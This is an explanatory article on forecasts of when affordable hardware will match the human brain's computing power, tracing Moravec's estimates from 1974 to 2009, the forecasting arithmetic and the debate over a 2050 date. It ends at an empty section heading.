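# Forecasts of brain-equivalent computing power, and whether hardware stops limiting AI around 2050

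## How a brain-equivalent forecast works and what the 2050 claim says

A brain-equivalent forecast is an estimate of the year when a computer as powerful as the human brain will become affordable. The roboticist Hans Moravec began making such estimates in the 1970s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others later did the same. They treat the brain as a machine that performs some number of operations each second, and they rely on the long fall in the price of computing. Many of their dates are before or near 2050. These dates are the basis for the claim that, if trends hold, computer hardware will stop limiting artificial intelligence around 2050.

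In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2015) called this the most common way of dating human-level AI by extending a trend, but put very little weight on it. Katja Grace's *How AI timelines are estimated* (2015) reviewed the few analyses that the research group AI Impacts had found, and about half of the estimates came from extending hardware trends.

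### The four steps

The forecaster starts by estimating how many operations the brain performs each second. The usual unit today is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. Moravec used MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. He explained in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008) that an instruction is a very basic task, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result in memory.

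MIPS and FLOP/s are only roughly comparable. In a second article, Grace (2015) converted Moravec's brain figure of 100 million MIPS with a formula that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had fitted to real computers in a 2008 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The result was about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Counting one FLOP per instruction would instead give 10¹⁴, a roughly threefold difference that is small for this kind of forecast.

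No instrument can measure the brain's computing power directly, so forecasters estimate it. Some multiply the number of neurons by the connections per neuron and the signals per second. Others, including Moravec, find a computer program that does the job of one small piece of the brain and scale up from there. The results differ by many powers of ten, and it isn't clear what "equivalent to the brain" means. Joe Carlsmith, in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compared the problem to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. That question has no good answer, but an engineer could work out how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that does the same job. Carlsmith likewise estimates how much computing power should be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. The true minimum could be much lower.

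Next the forecaster picks a price for the hardware, and forecasters have chosen very different ones. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, chose $1,000 because humanlike machines make economic sense only when they cost less than humans. Grace found this reasoning hard to follow. A $1,000 machine that works forty hours a week for a few years costs about sixteen cents an hour, and it could earn several hundred times that. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) starts from a wage of $100 an hour, at which a machine that runs day and night for three years could cost $2.6 million and still be no more expensive per hour than a person. Peter McCluskey set a much higher price in *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017), guessing that large organisations would begin to pay once the cost fell to between $100,000 and $1 million an hour. Grace estimates that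 raising the threshold from $1,000 to $1 million brings the date forward by around fifteen years.

The forecaster then extends the trend in price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys. Many writers call this trend Moore's law, but strictly that law concerns the number of components on a chip. Gordon Moore noted in 1965 that this number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. More components per chip have usually meant more computing per dollar, but price-performance also depends on which computers one counts. In Sandberg and Bostrom's report for the Future of Humanity Institute, computing per dollar rises tenfold every 3.7 years on supercomputer prices (a doubling every 1.1 years) and every 6.4 years on ordinary commercial machines (a doubling every 1.9 years).

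Finally, the forecaster finds the year in which the chosen budget will buy as much computing power as the brain is estimated to have. This gives a date for the hardware but implies nothing about what the machine can do. Grace's version of the method therefore adds a guess at how long the software will take once the hardware exists, and researchers have long disputed how much time to allow.

### The arithmetic

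The whole method fits in one line:

t = D × log₂(B / (P × k))

B is the brain's operations per second, P is the budget in dollars, k is the number of operations per second that a dollar buys today, and D is the doubling time of price-performance in years. The budget buys P × k operations per second now, so price-performance must improve by a factor of B / (P × k). The base-2 logarithm of that factor is the number of doublings needed, and multiplying it by D gives t, the wait in years.

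To illustrate with invented round numbers, suppose the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the buyer has $1,000, and a dollar buys 10⁹ FLOP/s. The budget then buys 10¹² FLOP/s, a thousandth of a brain. Ten doublings close the gap, because they multiply a quantity by 1,024. That takes 15 years if price-performance doubles every 1.5 years, 25 years if it doubles every 2.5, and 40 years if it doubles every 4. A forecaster using these numbers in 2010 would have predicted 2025, 2035 or 2050, depending on the doubling time.

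If the brain figure was a thousand times too low and should have been 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the gap is a millionfold and takes twenty doublings to close. A brain figure a thousand times higher always adds ten doublings. Here that doubles the wait, to 30, 50 or 80 years, because the original gap was also a thousandfold. A larger budget shortens the wait. With the original brain figure, a buyer who has $1 million instead of $1,000 does not have to wait at all.

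A forecast date depends on the logarithm of the brain estimate. Kurzweil therefore argued in *the law of accelerating returns* (2001) that errors of orders of magnitude in the estimate move the date by relatively few years, and the Future of Humanity Institute report adds about five years for each extra factor of ten. This is reasonable at the growth rates they assumed, but the shift is larger when growth is slower. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take five years if the doubling time D is 1.5 years and thirteen if D is 4. At the slower rate, if two respectable brain estimates differ by a factor of a million, their forecast dates are eighty years apart.

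The doubling time D is outside the logarithm, so if it turns out to be twice as long as the forecaster thought, the wait also doubles. Measured values of D differ considerably. AI Impacts published the same formula as T = log_R(H/C), where H is the brain's computing per dollar at human cost (B/P above), C is today's computing per dollar (k above) and R is the factor by which price-performance grows each year. Its range for R is 1.16 to 1.78, which corresponds to doubling times of 4.7 years and 1.2 years. For the invented thousandfold gap, the wait would be nearly 47 years at the slower rate and 12 years at the faster one.

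### Three meanings of "hardware stops being the bottleneck"

The claim that hardware will stop limiting AI can be read in three ways. On the run-time reading, people can afford a computer fast enough to run a finished brain-equivalent system. On the training reading, somebody can afford the computing needed to produce such a system by learning. On the saturation reading, more hardware would no longer speed AI up. When the formula uses an estimate of the brain's computing power, it gives a date only for the run-time reading.

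Run-time compute is a speed, measured in FLOP/s, while training compute is a total, measured in FLOP. Training compute can be enormous because a system has to run many times to learn. Carlsmith, writing for Open Philanthropy, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that trained on about 5 million games of Go. McCluskey, in *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines*, expected developers to try something like raising a child many times before they got a good enough starting point.

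The invented brain of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Suppose growing up takes one pass through thirty years of experience. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so one childhood takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose also that developers need a thousand times as much, because their methods learn more slowly than people do and many attempts fail. To complete those 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months, or 10⁷ seconds, they need 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is 100,000 brain-equivalent machines. When one such machine costs $1,000, running the finished system therefore requires $1,000 of hardware, while developing it in four months requires $100 million of hardware.

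Training could also come first. If it takes only as much computation as a brain performs in one childhood, a hundred machines would be enough, and a rich laboratory could train the system while each machine still cost $1 million, years before a $1,000 computer could run it.

Moravec distinguished early between the computing needed to train a robot and the computing needed to run it. He imagined big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, working through the training material so that the makers could copy the results into any number of cheaper machines. Even so, the famous dates are for the cheaper machines. Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, later drafted a forecast for training compute that accounts for better algorithms as well as cheaper hardware. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, the draft's estimates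 of the computing required span more than twenty powers of ten.

A training forecast has one advantage over the four-step method, which Carlsmith pointed out for Open Philanthropy. Training turns computing and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand, so an estimate of what training requires covers at least part of the software problem. The four-step method leaves that problem out entirely.

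No brain-equivalent date supports the saturation reading, though it is probably what the word "bottleneck" suggests to most people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the scaling up of computation as a critical driver of AI capability. There is no obvious reason for that to stop when a machine passes the brain's figure, since a laboratory with more hardware can still train larger systems, test more ideas and run more copies. Extra hardware would become useless only if a shortage of something else, such as data or good ideas, held AI back completely.

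### The 2050 claim in print

The 2050 claim is that if price-performance keeps improving at roughly its past rate, an affordable computer will match the brain's operations per second by about 2050, and a lack of hardware will no longer be what prevents human-level AI. The claim seems to have no single author and is best understood as a summary of several dated forecasts, which differ in what they predict for the date they give.

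Sandberg and Bostrom's report for the Future of Humanity Institute comes closest to the 2050 claim, including its condition. The report is about whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed software copy of a scanned brain. They estimated the earliest possible dates "assuming that Moore's law continues unchanged", and concluded that emulation should be possible before mid-century if a model of the neurons' electrical behaviour captures enough detail. For $1 million of hardware at this level of detail, the supercomputer trend gives 2033, but the trend in ordinary computers gives 2068, well after mid-century. It takes a $1 billion budget to bring the later date forward to about 2049. They also named raw computing power as one of the things most likely to hold large simulations back in the meantime.

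The familiar 2050 date refers to intelligence rather than hardware. It appears in the subtitle of Moravec's 2008 Scientific American article as the time by which robot brains will start to rival human intelligence. In the text, Moravec gives an earlier date, 2040, for a robot with human intellectual capabilities. He expects personal computers to close the hardware gap in only 20 or 30 years "at the present pace", or around 2028 to 2038.

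Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy computing power equal to one human brain around 2023 and to all human brains on Earth by 2050. Going from one brain to ten billion takes 33 doublings, which Kurzweil's model fits into 26 years, or one every nine and a half months. The model assumes that the doubling time keeps shrinking, since no fixed doubling time from the past gives that result. This is a much stronger assumption than people usually mean by "if trends hold".

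Other researchers repeated the idea with less arithmetic. In his essay *2006* (2007), Jürgen Schmidhuber expected even cheap devices to have many "brain powers" by 2031. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) attributes the optimism about human-level AI to a belief that a single computer would reach the brain's raw power in 20 to 30 years and that software would follow soon after.

These dates are all for run-time compute, so the hardware trend has to hold only until the gap closes. If a $1,000 brain-equivalent computer goes on sale in 2035 and hardware progress stops in 2040, people can still buy the computer in 2050. Training may need far more computing than one such machine supplies, so a trend that ends in 2040 could leave a system affordable to run but too expensive to create.

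## Moravec's forecasts, 1974 to 2009

Moravec first estimated the brain's computing power in the early 1970s, when he was a student of John McCarthy at Stanford University. He was working on stereoscopic vision, judging distance from two views of the same scene, and the laboratory's PDP-10 computer was far too slow to do this in real time. Doing the work of a whole nervous system would presumably take much more computing power, and he tried to calculate how much.

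Moravec (2004) briefly recounts the forecasts that followed in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. He estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹² operations per second in 1974, 10¹³ in his book *Mind Children* (1988) and 10¹⁴ in 1998. Although his estimate rose tenfold between 1988 and 1998, he still expected a $1,000 machine to match the brain around 2030, because new data had persuaded him that computers were getting cheaper faster than before.

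### A million PDP-10s

The earliest method counted switching events in the brain and compared them with switching in computer circuits. Moravec set out this comparison at length in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), where he measured the computing power of brains and computers in bits per second. If a system can move to any of N equally likely states, and each move takes t seconds, its computing power is log₂(N) / t.

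Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing, and each able to change about once a millisecond. At one bit per neuron, that gives 4 × 10¹³ bits per second. In a microsecond, a PDP-10 could carry out any of 2⁵ instructions, using any of 2⁴ registers and any of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That is 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second. He lowered this to about 8.5 million because reordering the instructions often gives the same result. The brain's rate is nearly five million times the PDP-10's by these figures, though Moravec called the ratio "about a million". A PDP-10 executed just under a million instructions per second, so a million of them would execute about 10¹² per second, the figure he remembered for 1974.

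This measure counts all the states a system could reach, whether or not they are useful. A brain whose neurons all fired at random would get the maximum score. Moravec answered that neurons are probably wired efficiently, because evolution selects against waste.

He also estimated the gap from vision. The optic nerve has a million fibres, and the eye handles about ten images a second. He took the visual cortex to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as picking out edges. On these assumptions, the visual system performs 10,000 operations a second, each on a full million-point image. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec reduced this factor to 100,000 because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. The two results are compatible if vision takes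 up about a tenth of the brain.

Moravec plotted the price of a transistor from $100 around 1950 to a twentieth of a cent in 1976. He calculated a fall of about tenfold every five years after including gains in speed and reliability. In 1976 about $1,000 bought a small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so a million of them would have cost $1 billion. He expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, as manufacturers put processors into washing machines, televisions and cars, and tenfold in the five years after that. Human equivalence would then cost $1 million in about 1986. Without the faster fall from consumer goods, the price would not have reached $1 million until 1991.

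In 1974 Moravec thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could wire together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. People would develop the algorithms on the machine as it grew. By the end of the decade it was clear that nobody would fund this. He then guessed that an effort as large as that of the weapons laboratories could produce a supercomputer with the necessary power in about twenty years. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, and from then on he worked out when ordinary buyers could afford the hardware. This change of buyer delayed his forecast dates more than the increase in his estimate of the brain's computing power did.

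### McCarthy's objection

McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field was short of theory. Moravec recalled that McCarthy used to say AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a 1978 version with 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects, so McCarthy also wanted some funding.

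McCarthy replied to the 1976 essay in a page of notes, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He was not sure that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times more powerful, a thousand times the increase Moravec was asking for. He also thought that the computers of 1976 could achieve human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough. Both views imply that researchers did not yet know what to program. But McCarthy accepted that the shortest path to AI "may well include" Moravec's millionfold increase.

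McCarthy's best point was against Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. He called this "simply false" and used Moravec's own arithmetic to dispute it. If one operation on a million-point picture takes 160 seconds, a thousand operations take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time on his research. On the newer KL-10, the job would take about nine hours. A slow computer gives the same answer as a fast one but takes longer, so anyone who knew how to solve vision by brute force could have shown it working on a single picture over a weekend.

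*Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) keeps Moravec's sentence about brute force but also gives a better argument for faster computers. Moravec was trying to make a vehicle steer itself around obstacles with a television camera, and his program needed several minutes for each picture. He often couldn't tell whether a change had helped until the program had processed tens of pictures, which took hours. He could not reasonably try many promising ideas because they would have slowed the program by another factor of ten or a hundred. Faster computers would therefore help researchers find the software they lacked, which is a good reason to want them even if nobody knows the solution in advance.

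McCarthy did not dispute the hardware trend. He read the manuscript of *Mind Children* for Harvard University Press and recommended publication. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he described the projections of computer power as "rather dull, though not inaccurate". He was more critical of wishful thinking in the passages on building extremely small computers. He could agree with Moravec about when computers would reach a given speed and still disagree completely about when they would think.

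### The retina calculation

For *Mind Children*, Moravec redid the estimate starting from the retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose function he thought he understood. He later explained that the same number of switching events can produce very different amounts of useful computation, depending on how the parts are connected. With the retina, he could compare results rather than switching events.

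The retina is the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals through several kinds of neuron to about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each fibre reports on one small patch of the image, and signals an edge (a boundary between light and dark) or some motion there. In his 1998 paper Moravec took the retina to process about ten such images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or motion in comparable video. The calculation is then:

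1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second

The figure of 100 instructions comes from Moravec's own field and is probably the most solid number in the calculation. The multiplication by 100,000 is much weaker because it assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain does about as much computing as the same volume of retina. In *ripples and puddles*, an essay from 2000, Moravec wrote that most of the brain is mysterious but that its neurons seem to work about as hard as those in the visual system. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he called the step "a risky extrapolation" that would have to do until something better came along. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*,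 Carlsmith (2020) gave less weight to such estimates, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

The method has the advantage of not depending on a theory of how neurons compute. *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998) is an exchange between Moravec and readers of his 1998 paper. One reader, Paul Hughes, objected that neurons contain networks of tiny tubes called microtubules, which might also compute and raise the total at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had compared whole retinas with whole programs, so the comparison already included anything inside the cells that contributed to the result. That is a good answer if the retina sends the brain only information about edges and motion, but if the retina does more, the 1,000 MIPS estimate is too low.

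A rate of 100 million MIPS spread over 100 billion neurons is 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec accepted that this was probably not enough to simulate a neuron, because a real one can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. He had in mind efficient programs that imitate what a group of a thousand neurons does together. The figure is therefore an estimate for well-written AI software and would be too low for whole brain emulation.

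### Scaling by neurons or by volume

Moravec put the retina at a billion operations a second in both 1988 and 1998. His figure for the brain rose tenfold because he changed how he scaled up from the retina. In *Mind Children* he multiplied by 10,000, and he later said he had compared numbers of neurons. But the 1998 paper gives 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of 1,000. With those counts, the brain would need 10¹² operations a second, the same as his 1974 estimate.

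A ratio of 10,000 requires a brain of about a trillion neurons, which was within the range people used at the time. In *Brain limits*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle allowed for 10 billion to a trillion neurons, and so scaled up his retina estimate by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Alternatively, Moravec may have chosen 10,000 because it is midway on a logarithmic scale between the neuron ratio of 1,000 and the volume ratio of 100,000. His 2004 history mentions only the neuron count.

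Moravec switched to comparing volumes because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. In the peer commentary, Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the Future of Humanity Institute report, objected that volume is a poor guide because the retina has to be a thin sheet, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He preferred the ratio of neurons, which he put at between 1,000 and 10,000, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too small. This is backwards, because the smaller ratio lowers the estimate to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. Sandberg also gave a separate argument for a higher figure. He counted about 100 signals a second along each of 10¹⁴ links between groups of cortical neurons, which at one instruction per signal gave 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

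Moravec defended his use of volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons need about as much material and energy as one neuron of twice the size, so natural selection should favour the most computing per cubic millimetre, regardless of the number of cells. He admitted that the retina might be unusual. Because vision matters a great deal and the retina has to be thin and transparent, it may have evolved to be more densely packed than other tissue, which would make his brain figure too high. The figure could instead be too low if the need for transparency ruled out better designs that the rest of the brain could use.

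The volume ratio also depends on the size of the retina, and Moravec gave different sizes in different places. In the 1998 paper it is less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre at that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, and a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is 30,000 times larger. The ratio reaches 100,000 if the retina is about half a centimetre on each side. In the 1999 version of his Scientific American article the retina is about two centimetres across, but he counts only a layer a tenth of a millimetre thick, because the rest is mostly light-sensing cells. He says this layer weighs 0.02 grams and the brain 75,000 times as much. A disc with those dimensions would weigh about 0.03 grams, for a ratio of nearly 50,000. Counting the full thickness, including the light-sensing cells, would lower the ratio to about 10,000.

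The light sensors could arguably be left out, since they do little of the processing, but a brain also contains blood vessels and long-distance wiring, which Moravec did not deduct. His own measurements therefore support a ratio anywhere from about 10,000 to 100,000. Including the neuron ratio as well gives a range of 1 million to 100 million MIPS for the brain. That hundredfold range equals 6.6 doublings, or about seven to thirteen years if price-performance doubles every one to two years.

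### Deep Blue and the memory ratio

One of Moravec's two further arguments for 100 million MIPS came from chess. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 256 special-purpose chips that together examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue, a thirtieth of the estimate for a human brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to the strange problems of chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, and he took the close match as support for the retina calculation.

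The comparison with Deep Blue is weak support for Moravec's estimate. Nobody had measured the efficiency of Kasparov's brain at chess, and the figure of one thirtieth comes from dividing Deep Blue's power by the estimate Moravec wanted to check. If the brain's power were 10 million MIPS, Kasparov's efficiency would be about a third, and if it were 10 billion, about one in 3,000. Either could seem plausible. Moravec put a person's ability at general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, which implies an efficiency at arithmetic of less than one part in 10¹⁴. Because efficiency varies so much between tasks, chess alone can't establish the brain's total power. The 3 million MIPS also depends on the chess program, since one that played as well while examining fewer positions would need less power.

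Moravec's other argument was about memory. He noticed that computers of every period had about one byte of memory for each instruction they could execute in a second. Mid-sized machines of 1980 had a million bytes and executed a million instructions per second, and for supercomputers of 1990 both numbers were a billion. At this ratio, a computer takes about a second to run through its whole memory. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, and at one megabyte per MIPS it should run at 100 million MIPS, the same figure as the retina argument gave.

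The match is neat, but Moravec says only "lets say one byte's worth" about the storage in a synapse, though Sandberg said that experience with models of neurons seemed to support that figure. The more serious problem is that the ratio describes what people want from computers. Moravec explains that customers keep it steady by asking whether to spend their next dollar on speed or memory, and he lists machines that depart from it, such as video processors with many MIPS per megabyte and security cameras with very few. Apple sold Macintosh computers of the same speed, half a MIPS, with anything from an eighth of a megabyte to four megabytes. Because the ratio can vary by a factor of 32 within one product line, it is only a rough check on a brain estimate.

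### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Many AI researchers thought Moravec's dates absurdly early. Their programs could barely match insects after half a century of work, and some researchers expected human-level machines to take centuries. Moravec replied that the computing power available to AI programs had not grown for thirty of those years. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but a typical AI program still ran on about 1 MIPS.

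Tight funding kept AI researchers from getting much faster computers. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), a summary of part of his book *Robot*, Moravec lists the machines they used: $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years later. Budgets were shrinking and the number of researchers was growing, so falling prices mainly gave more people a computer. On the retina scale, 1 MIPS is worth about a thousand neurons, a hundredth of the around 100,000 in a housefly.

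After 1990 computer prices were so low that there was no reason to buy anything cheaper, and computing power began to double every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Results improved too. Programs could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, track patches of grey in an image at 10 MIPS, and follow a road at 100 MIPS. Reading programs recognised most printed text at 10 MIPS using rules written by people, and above 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

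Chess is a useful comparison because it was the one highly visible part of AI that kept getting faster hardware. Computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity, and the rating of the best programs rose from about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. Moravec credited a few good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. Fields limited to 1 MIPS mostly did not improve. This contrast is better evidence than the Kasparov ratio, though playing a single game with fixed rules is very different from general intelligence.

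The economist Robin Hanson said the paper had made him consider becoming much more hopeful about AI, but he raised two difficulties. First, he asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one available. If it depended on the typical computer, AI could speed up by dismissing most of its researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Second, many researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because those fields looked limited by computing power. They had worked instead on problems that seemed to need a lot of knowledge, and success in chess is weak evidence of how fast that work would go.

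Moravec answered the funding question partly from experience. AI laboratories did receive a few Connection Machines, supercomputers with 4,096 small processors each. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on one and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, when the workstation on his desk did 20. Concentrating all the equipment on one per cent of the sites would have given those sites a hundred times the power, equivalent to about seven years of progress, but he thought the political reaction would have cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson noted that even after such a cut, each remaining site would have more computing power than before.

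Moravec then built a small model in which a researcher and a 100-MIPS workstation each cost $100,000 a year, the price of computing halves every year, and full AI requires 100 million MIPS. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough computing power in year 20, while ten researchers with a $10 million supercomputer each would have enough by year 14. He doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, since discoveries depend partly on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This concedes a good deal to Hanson, because once a few researchers have ample hardware, progress depends on the supply of ideas, and the model doesn't estimate how many ideas AI needs. Hanson observed that if extra people never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware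 became cheap enough.

Moravec agreed that if a few researchers were suddenly given enormous computing power, they would run into other bottlenecks, including a lack of knowledge. But he maintained that under the conditions of 1998, computing power determined the pace of progress. When another reader, Wlodzislaw Duch, complained that speed was only one necessary condition, Moravec asked whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is a thousand times smaller than a person's, and he thought AI had been working with a hundred-million-fold shortage of computing power. His argument persuasively explains why programs running at 1 MIPS failed, but it doesn't show that programs running at 100 million MIPS will succeed.

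### The chart of computing per $1,000

To estimate when the hardware would arrive, Moravec plotted about 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997 by the number of MIPS that $1,000 would buy. Steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line on the plot's logarithmic vertical scale, but his points curve upward, so the growth was accelerating. Mechanical and electromechanical calculators improved a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, doubling every four years. From 1940 to 1980 the gain was a millionfold, a doubling every two years. He put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s.

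In the paper, Moravec forecast that $1,000 computers with the power of a human brain would appear in the 2020s, and in homes "before 2030". A personal computer in 1997 ran at somewhat more than 100 MIPS, about a millionth of what he thought the brain required. Closing that gap takes 20 doublings, which would last until 2017 at one a year, 2027 at one every 18 months, or 2037 at one every two years. Although he described the 2020s as what "the present rate" would bring, his forecast allowed some margin for a slowdown. He also thought the pace might quicken again.

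In 1996, scientific magazines and newspapers carried articles warning that progress in electronics might end within a decade. A new chip factory would soon cost a billion dollars, and parts of a circuit were approaching 0.1 micrometres, small enough for electrons to leak out of transistors. Moravec had heard similar warnings in the mid-1970s, when the smallest details were about 3 micrometres across. Experienced engineers had given equally good reasons why chips could not shrink much further, but progress then sped up. He thought the engineers who wrote such articles were busy perfecting existing methods and hardly noticed the replacements already working in research laboratories. He expected familiar techniques to last another ten years, after which components that exploit quantum effects and work better as they get smaller would begin to replace them.

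One earlier false alarm is weak support for a thirty-year forecast. The 12-month doubling time comes from the newest and shortest part of the curve, which covers only a few years. Checking whether that rate lasted requires later price data.

### Dates for hardware and dates for minds

Moravec forecast both when a computer would have enough power for human intelligence and when a machine would have that intelligence. People who quote him often confuse the two dates, and he sometimes did too.

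| Forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Machine and price | Date for the hardware | Date for human-level machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, a few billion dollars | About 1984, with a crash programme | None given |
| Moravec, 1976 | About 10¹² | $1 million | About 1986 | None given |
| Moravec, late 1970s | 10¹² | Supercomputer, with effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 | None given |
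| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer; $1,000 personal computer | Before 2010; by 2030 | "Human equivalence" by about 2028 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Largest supercomputers; $1,000 computer | About 2008; the 2020s | Before about 2050 |
| Scientific American, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | Personal computer | About 2029 to 2039 | 2040 in the text, 2050 in the subtitle |
| Scientific American, 2008 | 10¹⁴ | Personal computer | About 2028 to 2038 | 2040 in the text, 2050 in the subtitle |

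The two hardware dates in *Mind Children* follow from one trend. A fall in price from $10 million to $1,000 over 20 years means the price halves just over 13 times, or once every 18 months. In 2004 Moravec remembered the forecast as a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030, and the same trend would give a machine at that price in about 2025. He also mentions in his history that Virginia Tech built a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 for about $6 million and measured it at over 10 trillion operations a second, so the supercomputer forecast came true early.

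The book's predictions about intelligence are less clear. According to the publisher's description, machines would reach human equivalence within forty years, which could refer to their computing power or to their minds. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later read the book as predicting human-level AI around 2010, the book's date for the supercomputer.

Ten years later Moravec thought that the biggest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of the human brain, and that their successors in a decade would be more than powerful enough to match it. He didn't expect anyone to use them for AI, because a $20 million machine was more valuable for weather, physics and weapons calculations than for imitating one person, when millions of people were available more cheaply. David Villa suggested in the peer commentary that somebody might pay to prove it could be done, or because a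 slightly larger investment might produce something smarter than a person that could then improve itself. Moravec answered that such a project would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that nobody in power saw the need. He expected exponential gains from waiting but only linear gains from spending more, so he was content to work patiently towards "AI around 2020".

In both that remark and his model with the thousand researchers, which also ends about 2018, Moravec assumes that AI arrives when the hardware does. He allowed more time elsewhere. In the 1998 paper he compares human abilities to a landscape that rising water is slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills and social interaction on the peaks. He expects the water to cover the last peaks within another half century. According to a record kept by Elon University, he gave 2040 as the date for robots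 as smart as people in a 1995 article in Wired. The publisher's summary of *Robot* (1999) gives the same date and has machines surpassing people by 2050.

Moravec expected robots to be developed in stages during the years between the arrival of the hardware and human-level intelligence. In Scientific American he wrote that the first generation of general-purpose robots would have the abilities of a lizard by 2010. Later generations would match a mouse at 100,000 MIPS, a monkey at 5 million and a human at 100 million. Each generation would earn enough money to pay for work on the next. He was confident that engineers could find the software by trial and error because, by his estimate, evolution had produced natural intelligence in at most 10¹⁸ survival experiments, including failures.

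The subtitle about 2050 dates from December 1999, when the article first appeared. The text made a bolder forecast, that robot intelligence would surpass ours "well before 2050". Moravec wrote that a typical personal computer was a million times too weak and that the gap would close in 30 or 40 years "at the present pace". A millionfold gap takes 20 doublings, so it would close in 20 years at the yearly doubling he reported for the 1990s. Closing it in 30 or 40 years would take a doubling every 18 or 24 months, the rates he gave for earlier decades.

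Scientific American reprinted the article in a special report in 2008 and put it online in 2009. By then Moravec judged the gap to be 10,000-fold and now expected a wait of 20 or 30 years. This is a smaller revision than it looks, because nine years had passed and the hardware dates moved by only one year.

Moravec's forecasts for nearer milestones held up less well. In 1999 he estimated that a robot needed 1,000 MIPS, which he called the mental power of a guppy, to find its way reliably through unfamiliar buildings. In 2008, when ordinary computers had reached 10,000 MIPS, he put the guppy at 10,000. He also raised his figure for a lizard from 5,000 MIPS to 20,000, but still expected robots to reach that level by 2010.

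## Larger estimates of the brain and later dates, 1998 to 2008

Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second assumes efficient programs that do not simulate individual neurons. Other forecasters counted the signals passing between neurons, or the electrical and chemical changes inside them, and most of them got larger figures. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) collected estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second. If computing per dollar rises tenfold every five years, a computer of a given price would reach the highest estimate eighty years after the lowest.

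### Bostrom's count of signals

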